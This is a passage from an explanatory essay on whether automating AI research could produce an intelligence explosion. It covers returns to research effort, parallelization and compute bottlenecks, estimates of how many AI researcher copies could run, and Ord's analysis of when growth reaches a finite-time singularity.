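Jones designed the equation for economies that grow by a few percent a year. In an intelligence explosion, the research workforce would grow by orders of magnitude in a few years, which nobody has ever observed. The equation also has the strange implication that, for any λ above zero, enough researchers could make any finite improvement in five minutes.

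Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that effective research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing and combining their work, which he calls "parallelization technology." He gives the example of engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. They couldn't do it in ten minutes, however many people joined the team, because they would have to try some changes and learn from the results before trying others. A good simulator of the factory would serve as parallelization technology by letting them test more changes at once. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is a current example.

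He thinks researchers have usually been the scarcer of the two, so the old estimates of r didn't need to account for this limit. The limit could become important if automation multiplied the number of researchers. If parallelization technology improved at least as fast as research effort grew, an explosion would go ahead as the standard model predicts. If it improved more slowly, an explosion could still happen but would take longer. If it improved only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research might raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely. An explosion on fixed inputs would still require an r of at least 1, but even an r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict one.

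AI researchers might be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and read each other's code and results. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins would have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr together. Developers might eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, though Trammell considers the current lack of variety in AI teams a severe limitation.

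This objection is more useful than the general complaint that the model is too simple, because somebody could test it. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same research problem, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small open language model. The results would show at what size the groups began to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools let larger groups work productively. Fixing the time helps distinguish losses due to duplicated work (measured by λ) from the growing difficulty of finding ideas (measured by β). The historical data mix the two effects.

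AI companies could also measure the value of labour and compute by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each and comparing what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues admit that this would be expensive, and suggest replacing human labour with AI labour to reduce the cost. A company could more cheaply ask its research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. These methods would not fully settle what happens at the frontier, because only a few companies can afford tests at that scale.

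### Chollet's argument from the history of science

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, drew a much more pessimistic lesson from the history of science in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that science is already a self-improving system, because its discoveries produce better tools for making discoveries. The number of researchers had been doubling every 15 to 20 years, and their computers had been improving exponentially. Yet he thought that physics, mathematics and medicine were advancing at about the same pace as they had for decades. He attributed this to problems getting harder, larger groups being harder to coordinate, and each new generation having more to learn. He expected a self-improving AI to face the same kinds of obstacles.

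Part of the disagreement is about which units to measure progress in. If physicists make the same number of important discoveries every decade, their progress is linear when counted in discoveries. But if each discovery makes some technology 50% better, that technology improves exponentially. The efficiency of machine learning algorithms has grown by a multiple each year, so its growth hasn't been linear.

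Steady progress from growing effort also can't show whether r is above 1. In the standard model, if the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, efficiency settles into steady growth too, whether r is 0.5 or 5. Human science stays on this path because the size of its workforce depends on population, education and budgets rather than on its discoveries. Better tools help researchers but don't increase their number. Yudkowsky's objection to predictions from human history also applies, since scientists have never been able to use their discoveries to improve their own brains.

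Chollet's argument is strongest if the abilities that make an AI a better researcher improve linearly. Suppose research ability rose by the same number of units each year while effort grew exponentially. An AI whose research effort grew only in proportion to its ability would then take longer to gain each further unit. Capability scores somewhat fit this pattern, since they have tended to rise by a fixed number of points each time compute grows by a given factor. But a point on such a scale has no natural value, so the argument depends on how much research effort each extra point adds.

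### From better algorithms to better researchers

Cunningham and colleagues build this question into their model. In the simple version above, better software means more copies of the same AI researcher. In theirs, better algorithms raise the AI's capabilities, and those capabilities raise research effort. Progress accelerates if:

r × (gain in research effort from capability) × (gain in capability from efficiency) > 1

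The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining scores from many tests, using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Multiplying training compute by e, or about 2.7, has added roughly 6.5 points to a model's score. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, doubling algorithmic efficiency should add about 4.5 points.

With r at 1, the pace holds steady only if each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort. The 4.5 extra points must therefore double research effort, so each point has to add a little over 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this reckoning Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

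They then estimate the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineering. Anthropic staff who answered a survey in 2026 thought Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9% per point. Doubling efficiency would then raise research effort by just under half, which isn't enough to keep up with the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

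Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Human labour is also only one part of research, so even a real fourfold gain in labour would increase research effort by less than fourfold. Both points suggest the feedback was weaker than estimated. But the value of a point may have risen recently, which the average would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of those points would have been worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the value of a point has been increasing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

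The threshold also depends heavily on r. If r is 2.1, as Ho's guess about algorithmic progress implies, each point would need to add only about 7%, and the estimated 9% would be more than enough. So the conclusion could change with the value of r, which nobody knows to within a factor of two. In an accompanying note, Whitfill and Cunningham describe the calculation as a very loose first draft. They consider the effect of capabilities on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

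Their model is more useful for explaining how an acceleration could begin and then stop. Suppose a training run spends half its compute on a process that AI can improve and half on one that it can't. Even if AI cut the first process's compute to zero, the run would still need half as much compute as before. The resulting "growth spurt" would end unless AI also learned to improve the second process. Some improvements also have low ceilings. If a piece of software already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, neither a human nor an AI can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with finding new architectures.

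An acceleration could also be narrow. AI might surpass people at optimising algorithms while a shortage of data held back its other practical abilities. It would then improve its own algorithms faster than any human could, and keep accelerating, with little effect on the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything at once. But an AI that only optimised algorithms could still discover one that learned from far fewer examples, which might ease the data shortage and broaden its abilities.

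### When several technologies improve together

The software model leaves out AI's potential contributions to other kinds of research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study a network of research fields in which progress in one can speed up progress in others. Better software can help engineers design chips, for instance, and better chips can help researchers improve software. A second feedback runs through the economy, where higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedbacks together overcome diminishing returns.

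AI researchers could outpace diminishing returns by improving several technologies together, even if they couldn't do so by improving any one alone. Suppose a 1% improvement in software makes software research 0.6% faster and chip research 0.5% faster, while a 1% improvement in chips makes chip research 0.6% faster and software research 0.5% faster. If only software improved, each 1% improvement would speed up software research by only 0.6%, so software's percentage growth rate would fall. But if both technologies improved by 1%, research in each would become about 1.1% faster, and both growth rates would rise.

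Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI. With software research fully automated and only 5% of the work automated in other sectors, it reached a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks didn't change the result as long as task automation advanced fast enough. Full automation of software research is a strong assumption, though the 5% is modest, and the speed of further automation is among the hardest things to predict. The simulation also doesn't address the question about fixed hardware, because it has other technologies and the economy growing along with the software.

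The economic feedback would probably be slower than the software feedback, because it requires earning or raising money and then building factories and data centres. Cunningham and colleagues see a smaller version already operating inside AI companies, where better models bring in money for more chips and data. For now, most of that money comes from investors who expect further progress, so the strength of this feedback depends partly on whether they continue to expect it.

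## How many AI researchers could run, and how far experiments would limit them

The chips that train an AI model can also run many copies of it, so an AI company could gain a large research workforce without new factories. In their Forethought report of March 2025, Eth and Davidson estimated that the hardware needed to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years as training runs grew.

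The number is so large because training a model takes far more computation than using it. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for every token, and generating a token takes about two. Suppose a company trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. If the same chips then generated text as efficiently as they trained the model, they could produce 45 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or about 5.2 million a second. That is enough to run about 400,000 copies of the model, whatever its size, at ten words (about 13 tokens) a second each. Chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train, so the real number would be lower.

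One copy may not do as much work as one researcher, though. Eth and Davidson point out that the first AI able to do all AI research might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, at least until better algorithms reduced the computing power each copy needed.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* tried to allow for this in October 2025. It estimated that GPT-5 was generating about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5 would equal 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that took people an hour, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million. Combining the two methods gave a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90%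 interval from 400,000 to 300 million. This counted only tasks that AI could already do, and most of the chips running GPT-5 were busy serving customers. Still, the leading AI companies together employed only around 10,000 people, far fewer than even the low end of that interval.

Eth and Davidson guessed that this much extra labour would shorten the efficiency doubling time from about six months to one or two. That is a three- to sixfold speed-up from a workforce perhaps hundreds of times larger, so they already assumed that most of the extra labour would add little.

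### More copies, faster thinking and better judgement

A company can use its chips to run many copies of an AI slowly or, within limits, fewer copies quickly. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed.

As Yudkowsky argued, making researchers faster helps more than adding researchers. Suppose a project has ten steps, each of which takes an hour of thought and depends on the result of the one before. One researcher finishes in ten hours. A thousand copies could compare answers at every step, but they would still need nearly ten hours. A researcher who thinks a thousand times faster finishes in 36 seconds, and could complete another 999 projects like it in the rest of the ten hours. Even when copies can share the work, a thousand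 of them would speed it up only about 63-fold if λ were 0.6, as in the earlier examples.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland used three imaginary companies with the same total compute to estimate the combined effect of speed, numbers and skill.

| Company | Working time | Staff | Ability of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | Nobody above today's median |
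| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | The usual mix |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | All as good as the best today |

AutomatedCorp is an imagined company whose AI researchers do 50 years of thinking in one year. It has 50 times as many staff as NormalCorp, which has five times as many as SlowCorp. SlowCorp's researchers are also slower than NormalCorp's, and most people would expect it to achieve far less. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's whole output in a tenth of its time or less. They argue that if fewer and slower researchers would reduce progress that much, more and faster ones should increase it by a similar amount. They allow for more duplicated work in the larger company by treating its 50-fold increase in staff as about equal in effect to the fivefold increase from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. Their best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make progress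 about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

The comparison fails if companies already have about as much labour as their compute can use. Similarly, a farm with a hundredth of its usual water grows very little wheat, but a hundred times the usual water hardly helps. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that research compute has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since AlexNet, so today's balance between labour and compute is probably not special. That's a reasonable point, since researchers in 2012 made progress with very little compute each. But the largest models were also tiny then, so those researchers could still run experiments close to full size.

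Better judgement could matter as much as speed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) mentions a survey of eight human AI researchers. Their median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The survey is small and the answers are guesses, but it suggests that a company might gain more from improving its AI researchers than from running more of them.

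*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli, concludes that a self-sustaining acceleration requires AI to become both more efficient, so that more copies can run on the same chips, and more capable. Tadepalli treats research as many different tasks, some of which only people can do. More copies would speed up the automated tasks, but the tasks left to people would eventually limit progress. A more capable AI could take on more tasks, but without more chips or greater efficiency, the same number of copies would have to cover them all. In simulations based on recent progress, acceleration occurred 49% of the time, and growth in the number of copies was usually the weaker of the two factors. The model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of that compute would stop the acceleration.

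### Experiments need the same chips

Suppose each step of the ten-step project also needs an hour-long experiment. The ordinary researcher takes 20 hours. The one who thinks a thousand times faster takes 10 hours and 36 seconds, so they finish the project less than twice as fast. More chips might shorten the experiments, but an AI on fixed hardware wouldn't have them.

Experiments already use most research and development compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of this compute for experiments and 10% for the final training of models it released. AIs working as researchers would compete with those experiments for chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* reaches the extreme conclusion that if an AI's ideas were only as good as the best human researcher's, a company short of experiment compute should run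 no copies of it. This assumes that people already supply all the good ideas the company can test, and that AI does nothing to reduce the compute each test needs. Still, the argument shows why improving an AI's ideas would be much more valuable than increasing their number.

Researchers whom Forethought interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck. They still thought abundant AI labour might speed up AI progress by a factor of 2 to 20, mostly by getting more out of each experiment.

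### How well labour can replace compute

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is infinite, labour and compute are perfect substitutes, and a company can make up for missing compute by adding enough researchers. If σ is 0, they are perfect complements, meaning every experiment needs a fixed amount of each, so adding researchers without adding compute achieves nothing.

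The Cobb-Douglas case, with σ equal to 1, lies between these extremes. If labour (L) and compute (K) have equal weights, the pace of progress is proportional to √(L × K). With compute fixed, nine times the labour triples the pace, and a hundred times the labour makes it ten times faster. Each extra researcher adds less than the last, but the pace has no upper limit.

A more general formula covers all of these cases:

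Pace = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

If ρ is below 0, which means σ is below 1, the pace of research has a ceiling that adding labour cannot raise. The table shows how much faster research would go if labour increased while compute stayed the same.

| Elasticity (σ) | 9 times the labour | 1 million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5 times | 500,000 times | No ceiling |
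| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3 times | 1,000 times | No ceiling |
| 0.83 | 2.7 times | 24 times | 32 times |
| 0.71 | 2.4 times | 5.6 times | 5.7 times |
| 0 (perfect complements) | No change | No change | No change |

With nine times the labour, the three middle rows are almost the same, so a company measuring its first gains from AI researchers could easily miss a limit that would later stop further gains.

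Economists have estimated σ at about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, progress could never be more than about six times as fast as now. Davidson finds this implausible, because the same ceiling would apply to trillions of superintelligent researchers. He also doubts that the manufacturing estimates apply, because they come from places where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, and they describe the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. He thinks σ for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1, which would leave the early stages of an explosion mostly unaffected.

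A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives another reason to doubt a low ceiling. The commenter imagines today's AI companies with the same staff but no computer except a man with an abacus. The formula could just as easily predict that giving them modern chips would make their research only about four times as fast, which is absurd. The formula is least reliable for changes this large, which an intelligence explosion would involve.

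The need for experiments could prevent an explosion even without a ceiling. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending. In a Cobb-Douglas model, this would give labour a weight of one third, so multiplying labour by nine would only slightly more than double the pace of progress. If AI efficiency added only to labour, the one-third weight would also divide the returns ratio, r, by three. All of their central estimates of r would then fall below 1, so progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

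### What four laboratories' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research itself, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that time. Companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee if compute can easily replace labour, and only slightly more if it can't.

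They tested this in two ways. In one, they treated the input to research as the total compute for experiments and estimated σ at 2.58, which means that halving the price of compute relative to wages would lead companies to use about six times as much compute per employee. Labour and compute would then be good substitutes.

The other version measured how many experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. As those models grew, such experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though each operation became cheaper. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would make labour and large experiments perfect complements.

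If total compute is the right measure, AI labour can make up for a lack of chips, and whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly returns diminish. If large experiments are the right measure, extra AI researchers soon become useless. An explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find that even a fixed team of humans would set one off, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible.

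Neither estimate is reliable. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and some of the wages come from job advertisements. The worst problem is that Whitfill and Wu assumed every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. This effectively assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs whose relationship they wanted to measure. They acknowledge that this could make the second result badly wrong. The ratio also looks very different from the later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments, though the two may define research differently.

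The result for total compute is shaky too. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute, σ fell from 2.58, which implies substitutes, to 0.89, which implies complements. In a later discussion, Whitfill agreed that the original estimate was wrong if better algorithms make experiments cheaper, because compute would then have become cheaper than the data showed. Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 paper calls Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive, and both are among its co-authors.

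### Getting more from the same compute

An AI could get more out of scarce compute by choosing its experiments better. Eth and Davidson suggest that AI researchers would find bugs before an experiment started, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and compare it with every earlier result. Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at such choices. According to Anthropic figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the company's Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for its 2025 models. But avoiding waste has a limited benefit. If half of all experiments are useless, perfect choices can only double the number of useful ones. Finding much more informative experiments might help more, but nobody knows by how much.

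AI researchers could also work on improvements that need little experiment compute, such as better scaffolding, prompts and fine-tuning. Davidson argues that one such route would be enough for an explosion, so bottlenecks would have to block all of them to prevent it. This is right if a single route can keep producing large gains. If the gains from each route soon run out, AI researchers would have to return to compute-heavy experiments.

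The most important reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The pace of research then doubles in every row of the table above, even if the two inputs are perfect complements. The ceiling exists only if better algorithms don't let the same chips run more experiments. Whitfill accepted this argument for total compute, provided that the same improvements reduce the compute needed for both AI researchers and experiments. They might not, because most experiments use compute to train models, while AI researchers use it for inference.

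The reply is harder to defend if the experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. A company that becomes twice as efficient usually trains a better model with the same compute, so it can't run any more near-full-size experiments than before. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years. The world could therefore run fewer and fewer of these experiments, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. That is good evidence against perfect complements, though some of the measured progress came from the growth in training runs.

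Companies could also stop making their training runs bigger. In the LessWrong discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, one reply suggested that AI researchers could aim for a training run of about 10^25 operations, perhaps a thousandth of the largest possible, and run many experiments close to that size. They would give up the benefits of a bigger run, but every gain in efficiency would let them run more relevant experiments. This looks more practical now that Anthropic has trained some frontier models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

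### Whether small experiments predict large results

How far experiments would limit AI researchers depends largely on whether they can learn what works in large models by testing small ones. In the best-known success, OpenAI accurately predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth as much compute. If this worked for every research question, a company could run a thousand small experiments with the compute needed for one large one.

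But OpenAI was predicting the effect of using more compute, which is easier than predicting which of two methods will work better at large scale. Small training runs, for example, gave little sign of the advantage of Chinchilla's rule. Researchers can reduce the risk of choosing the wrong method by testing each one at several sizes and extending the trend, as Gundlach and colleagues did with LSTMs and transformers, though the prediction becomes less certain the further they extend the trend.

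AI researchers might become better at predicting full-size results from small runs. In the version of Whitfill and Wu's model with large experiments, if they could learn from runs a thousandth of full size but no smaller, they could do a thousand times as many useful experiments, but the ceiling would remain. It would keep rising only if AI could draw reliable conclusions from smaller and smaller fractions of a full run, and nobody has shown how small those fractions could get.

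Ho and Whitfill propose directly testing how well algorithms from small training runs work in larger ones. For now, small experiments seem good enough to reject most bad ideas but not to replace every large test. That would still allow a considerable speed-up. Davidson cautiously gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

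### Lambert's "lossy" self-improvement

Compute is only one possible limit on AI researchers. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert argues that every part of building a leading model creates friction, which increases as models become more complicated. He agrees that AI will be central to AI research and that it already makes researchers much more productive. But he expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential, because each round of improvement will lose some of the gains from the one before.

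Lambert thinks the kind of research that AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can run experiments for days to reduce a single measure, such as a model's loss, but a lower loss doesn't always make a model more useful. The best researchers make many improvements work together without damaging anything else. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in getting the last 1% to 3% of performance. He also remembers the excitement during his PhD about AutoML, a set of techniques for automatically finding better model designs, which never changed how he worked. Today's agents can do far more than AutoML could, so this precedent is weak evidence about them. Combining many improvements is a more serious problem, because it gets harder as their number grows.

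Lambert also expects people to keep control of the largest experiments, because billions of dollars' worth of compute is at stake and managers will argue over which projects should get it. He considers this a fairly small source of friction, though he doesn't expect better models to remove it.

Lambert's main objection is that thousands of agents can't work effectively on one problem. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents and perhaps something from 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks for agents every day. Like Trammell, he also worries about how alike the agents are. He compares the problem to Amdahl's law, which describes how much a computer can speed up a job by adding processors. If 90% of the job can be divided among processors and the other 10% has to happen in sequence, 30 processors make it about 7.7 times as fast, 300 make it about 9.7 times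 as fast, and no number can make it more than ten times as fast.

Amdahl's law describes a laboratory well if people have to plan and check everything the agents do, but the 10% isn't fixed. If AI learned to set its own tasks and check its own results, much of that work could go as fast as the AI could think. Lambert expects AI to have as much trouble managing hundreds of agents as people do, and he says the final bottlenecks are the intuition of the best few researchers and the time experiments take. Better AI could supply more of the intuition, but even a perfect research manager would have to wait for experiments to finish.

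## Why the advance could be fast and still finite

An AI could improve its own algorithms far faster than people do and still need days or months for each advance, because experiments and training runs take time. A laboratory that made ten years of progress in one year would be advancing quickly, but this would not be a finite-time singularity, in which a quantity such as software efficiency grows past every limit before a definite date. The standard equations often produce such singularities, so it helps to know where the infinity comes from and what would prevent it.

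### How a curve reaches infinity

In an earlier example, an AI laboratory with a returns ratio of 1.2 took one month to double its software's efficiency, and each later doubling took about 0.93 times as long as the one before. The first ten doublings took 7.5 months. By then a doubling took half a month, so the next ten took half as long as the first ten, and the ten after that took a quarter as long.

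| Doublings completed | Efficiency | Time so far | Next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 month |
| 10 | about 1,000 | 7.5 months | 15 days |
| 20 | about 1 million | 11.2 months | 8 days |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 14 months | 2 days |
| 100 | about 10^30 | 14.9 months | 43 minutes |

The total time stays under 15 months, however many doublings the laboratory completes. The limit is the first doubling time divided by one minus the ratio of each doubling time to the one before, or 1 / (1 − 0.933) ≈ 14.9 months. In an example from Eth and Davidson's Forethought report, the first doubling takes two months and each later one takes 75% as long as the last, so the limit is eight months.

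The bottom row is absurd because the laboratory would have to think of an improvement, test it and put it to use in 43 minutes, and soon in seconds. The equation contains no minimum time for this work, so the doublings can keep getting shorter. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) adds that this kind of equation can't show how uncertain the date is, or how a delay in putting new models to work would affect it.

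Ord illustrates this with a simpler version that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take over the work of making computers faster, and run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years. Yudkowsky later did the same calculation with a first doubling of 18 months.

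The roboticist Hans Moravec showed that the total time can be finite even if speed doesn't double with each generation. Suppose the first generation of machines takes two years to design its successor, and speed grows with the square of the generation number, so that the tenth generation is 100 times as fast as the first and the twentieth is 400 times as fast. All the generations together then take about 3.3 years. But if speed grows only in proportion to the generation number, so that the tenth is ten times as fast, the total has no limit. Real chips would also need factories, money and increasing amounts of research, which Solomonoff's sum leaves out.

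### Growth that keeps accelerating without a singularity

In the usual model, the speed of improvement is proportional to A^p, where A is efficiency and p is the growth exponent. If p is even slightly above 1, efficiency becomes infinite by a definite date. The model therefore cannot represent progress that keeps accelerating but stays finite. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an equation of this type, so its condition for self-sustaining acceleration is also its condition for a singularity. In the 49% of its simulations that accelerated, AI would have become infinitely advanced if the equation had continued to hold.

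Ord asks what happens if the speed of improvement depends on A in some other way, which he writes as f(A). The time needed for each small gain is the size of the gain divided by the speed at that point. Adding up these times gives the date of the singularity:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity

If the total is finite, there is a singularity. If it has no limit, there isn't one, however fast the growth.

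If f(A) is A × log(A), A grows faster than any exponential. Each doubling adds the same amount to the percentage growth rate, so the tenth doubling takes about a tenth as long as the first. The doubling times still add up without limit, so A stays finite at every date. The earlier example of an AI with a "rising pace" followed this pattern. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) also distinguishes this kind of growth from a singularity.

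A × log(A) could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as the total grew, by learning from the others' work. Ray Kurzweil is closely associated with the idea of a technological singularity, but he favoured this equation over those with a singularity because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord thinks the case is too narrow to matter much on its own, since duplicated work or ideas becoming harder to find could easily change the equation. His main argument is about how long each round of improvement takes.

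### Why a loop of fixed length never gets there

AI improvement comes in rounds. Researchers design a better system, train it, and use it to develop the next one. Ord calls the time for one round the generation time, and it can last months. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also grows in steps, because the sound has to travel back to the microphone before it can be amplified again. If the two are 30 metres apart, each step takes about a tenth of a second.

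Suppose every round takes a month. There are then only twelve rounds in a year, and each adds a finite amount, so efficiency must be finite at the end of that year and every later one, however large the gains are. If efficiency doubles in the first month, quadruples in the second, rises 16-fold in the third and 256-fold in the fourth, and continues in this pattern, by the end of the year it will be a number with more than 1,200 digits.

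Each generation in this example still takes a month, but the number of doublings in a month keeps rising, so the average time per doubling shrinks towards zero. This is easy to mistake for an approaching singularity. The usual equations don't distinguish generation time from doubling time, because in them each tiny improvement helps with the next one immediately.

A varying generation time doesn't change the result if it has a minimum. With a minimum of one second, there could be at most about 31.5 million rounds in a year, which is still a finite number.

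### Ord's theorem

A singularity is possible only if the rounds keep getting shorter without any minimum, and even that may not be enough. Ord proves that a process made up of separate rounds has a finite-time singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains add up to an infinite total.

If the generation times add up to a finite total, infinitely many rounds can happen before a definite date. If the gains also add up to an infinite total, those rounds carry the AI past every level. The AI passes every level by that date only if both conditions hold. Solomonoff's example meets both, since the times add up to four years and speed doubles without end.

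Ord illustrates this with two cases. In the first, the generation time is one month divided by the number of the round, and every round multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A reaches 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth round, just over two months in, it has more than 600 digits. There is no singularity, because the generation times, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ and so on, have no finite total. In the second, the generation time is one month divided by the number of the round to the power of 1.01, and the gains shrink from 1 to ½ to ⅓ and so on. The generation times add up to about 101 months, but the total gain has no limit, so there is a singularity.

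In practical terms, though, the process without the singularity is far more explosive. A month before becoming infinite, the process with the singularity will have gained only about 460 units in more than eight years, over about 10^200 rounds. The theorem is a good reason to reject a date on which some equation becomes infinite, but a poor guide to how dangerous or impressive progress would be before that date. Ord acknowledges that classifying growth by its behaviour at infinity is a problem when something will stop the real process much earlier.

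### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time needed for each round of improvement could approach zero. He expects it to fall from the time humans need towards some minimum, and describes four phases that could follow if each round improved the AI by the same percentage. At first, human researchers produce steady exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, the AI approaches the limit of how good it can be, and progress levels off.

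Suppose each round doubles efficiency and takes human researchers six months. AI then makes each round 20% shorter than the last, until the rounds reach a minimum of one month. Without the minimum, efficiency would become infinite after 30 months. With the minimum, the AI completes eight rounds in 25 months, which raises efficiency 256-fold, and then continues at one doubling a month. By month 30, efficiency has risen about 8,000-fold. It would rise another 4,000-fold each year after that until it came near the limit.

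This sequence assumes that each round brings the same percentage gain. If ideas got harder to find faster than AI researchers improved, growth would slow before the AI reached any final limit. But progress wouldn't have to accelerate to be dangerous. As Ord points out, AI that only made research ten times as fast would produce a decade of progress every year.

If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, it would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would be finite on every date. An observer using the usual equation could easily mistake this accelerating phase for the approach to a singularity. Ord therefore suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

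### When infinity is harmless

Some measures of AI can reach infinity without anything strange happening. Suppose an AI fails at 10% of its tasks, and the failure rate falls by one percentage point a month. It attempts an average of 10 tasks per failure at the start, 20 after five months and 100 after nine. After ten months it never fails, so the number of tasks per failure is infinite. This number has a finite-time singularity, even though the success rate only rose steadily from 90% to 100%.

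Ord warns that METR's time horizon, one of the best-known measures of AI progress, is somewhat like this. It is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with an infinite time horizon could do tasks of the kind in METR's test at any length, but it might still be poor at learning from a few examples or having original ideas. A longer time horizon also wouldn't necessarily shorten the rounds of self-improvement, because it measures the length of the tasks an AI can handle, not how fast it works.

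Changing to a logarithmic scale doesn't remove a singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that becomes infinite also becomes infinite. But it can turn faster-than-exponential growth into slower growth. The choice of scale therefore affects whether progress is "super-exponential" more than it affects whether progress has a singularity.

### Retraining and the shortest possible loop

The minimum generation time depends on what researchers want to improve. Ord estimates that a round could take decades for a new way of making chips, months for better pretraining, and seconds for better scaffolding. An AI could rewrite its own scaffolding thousands of times a day, but it would probably soon run out of useful changes unless the underlying model also improved.

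Improving an AI model usually means training a new one. A better architecture doesn't improve the AI systems already doing research, so a company has to train their successors with it. In March 2025, Davidson estimated that training a leading model took about three months. If that time couldn't be shortened, AI could go through at most four rounds of training a year, however quickly it came up with ideas.

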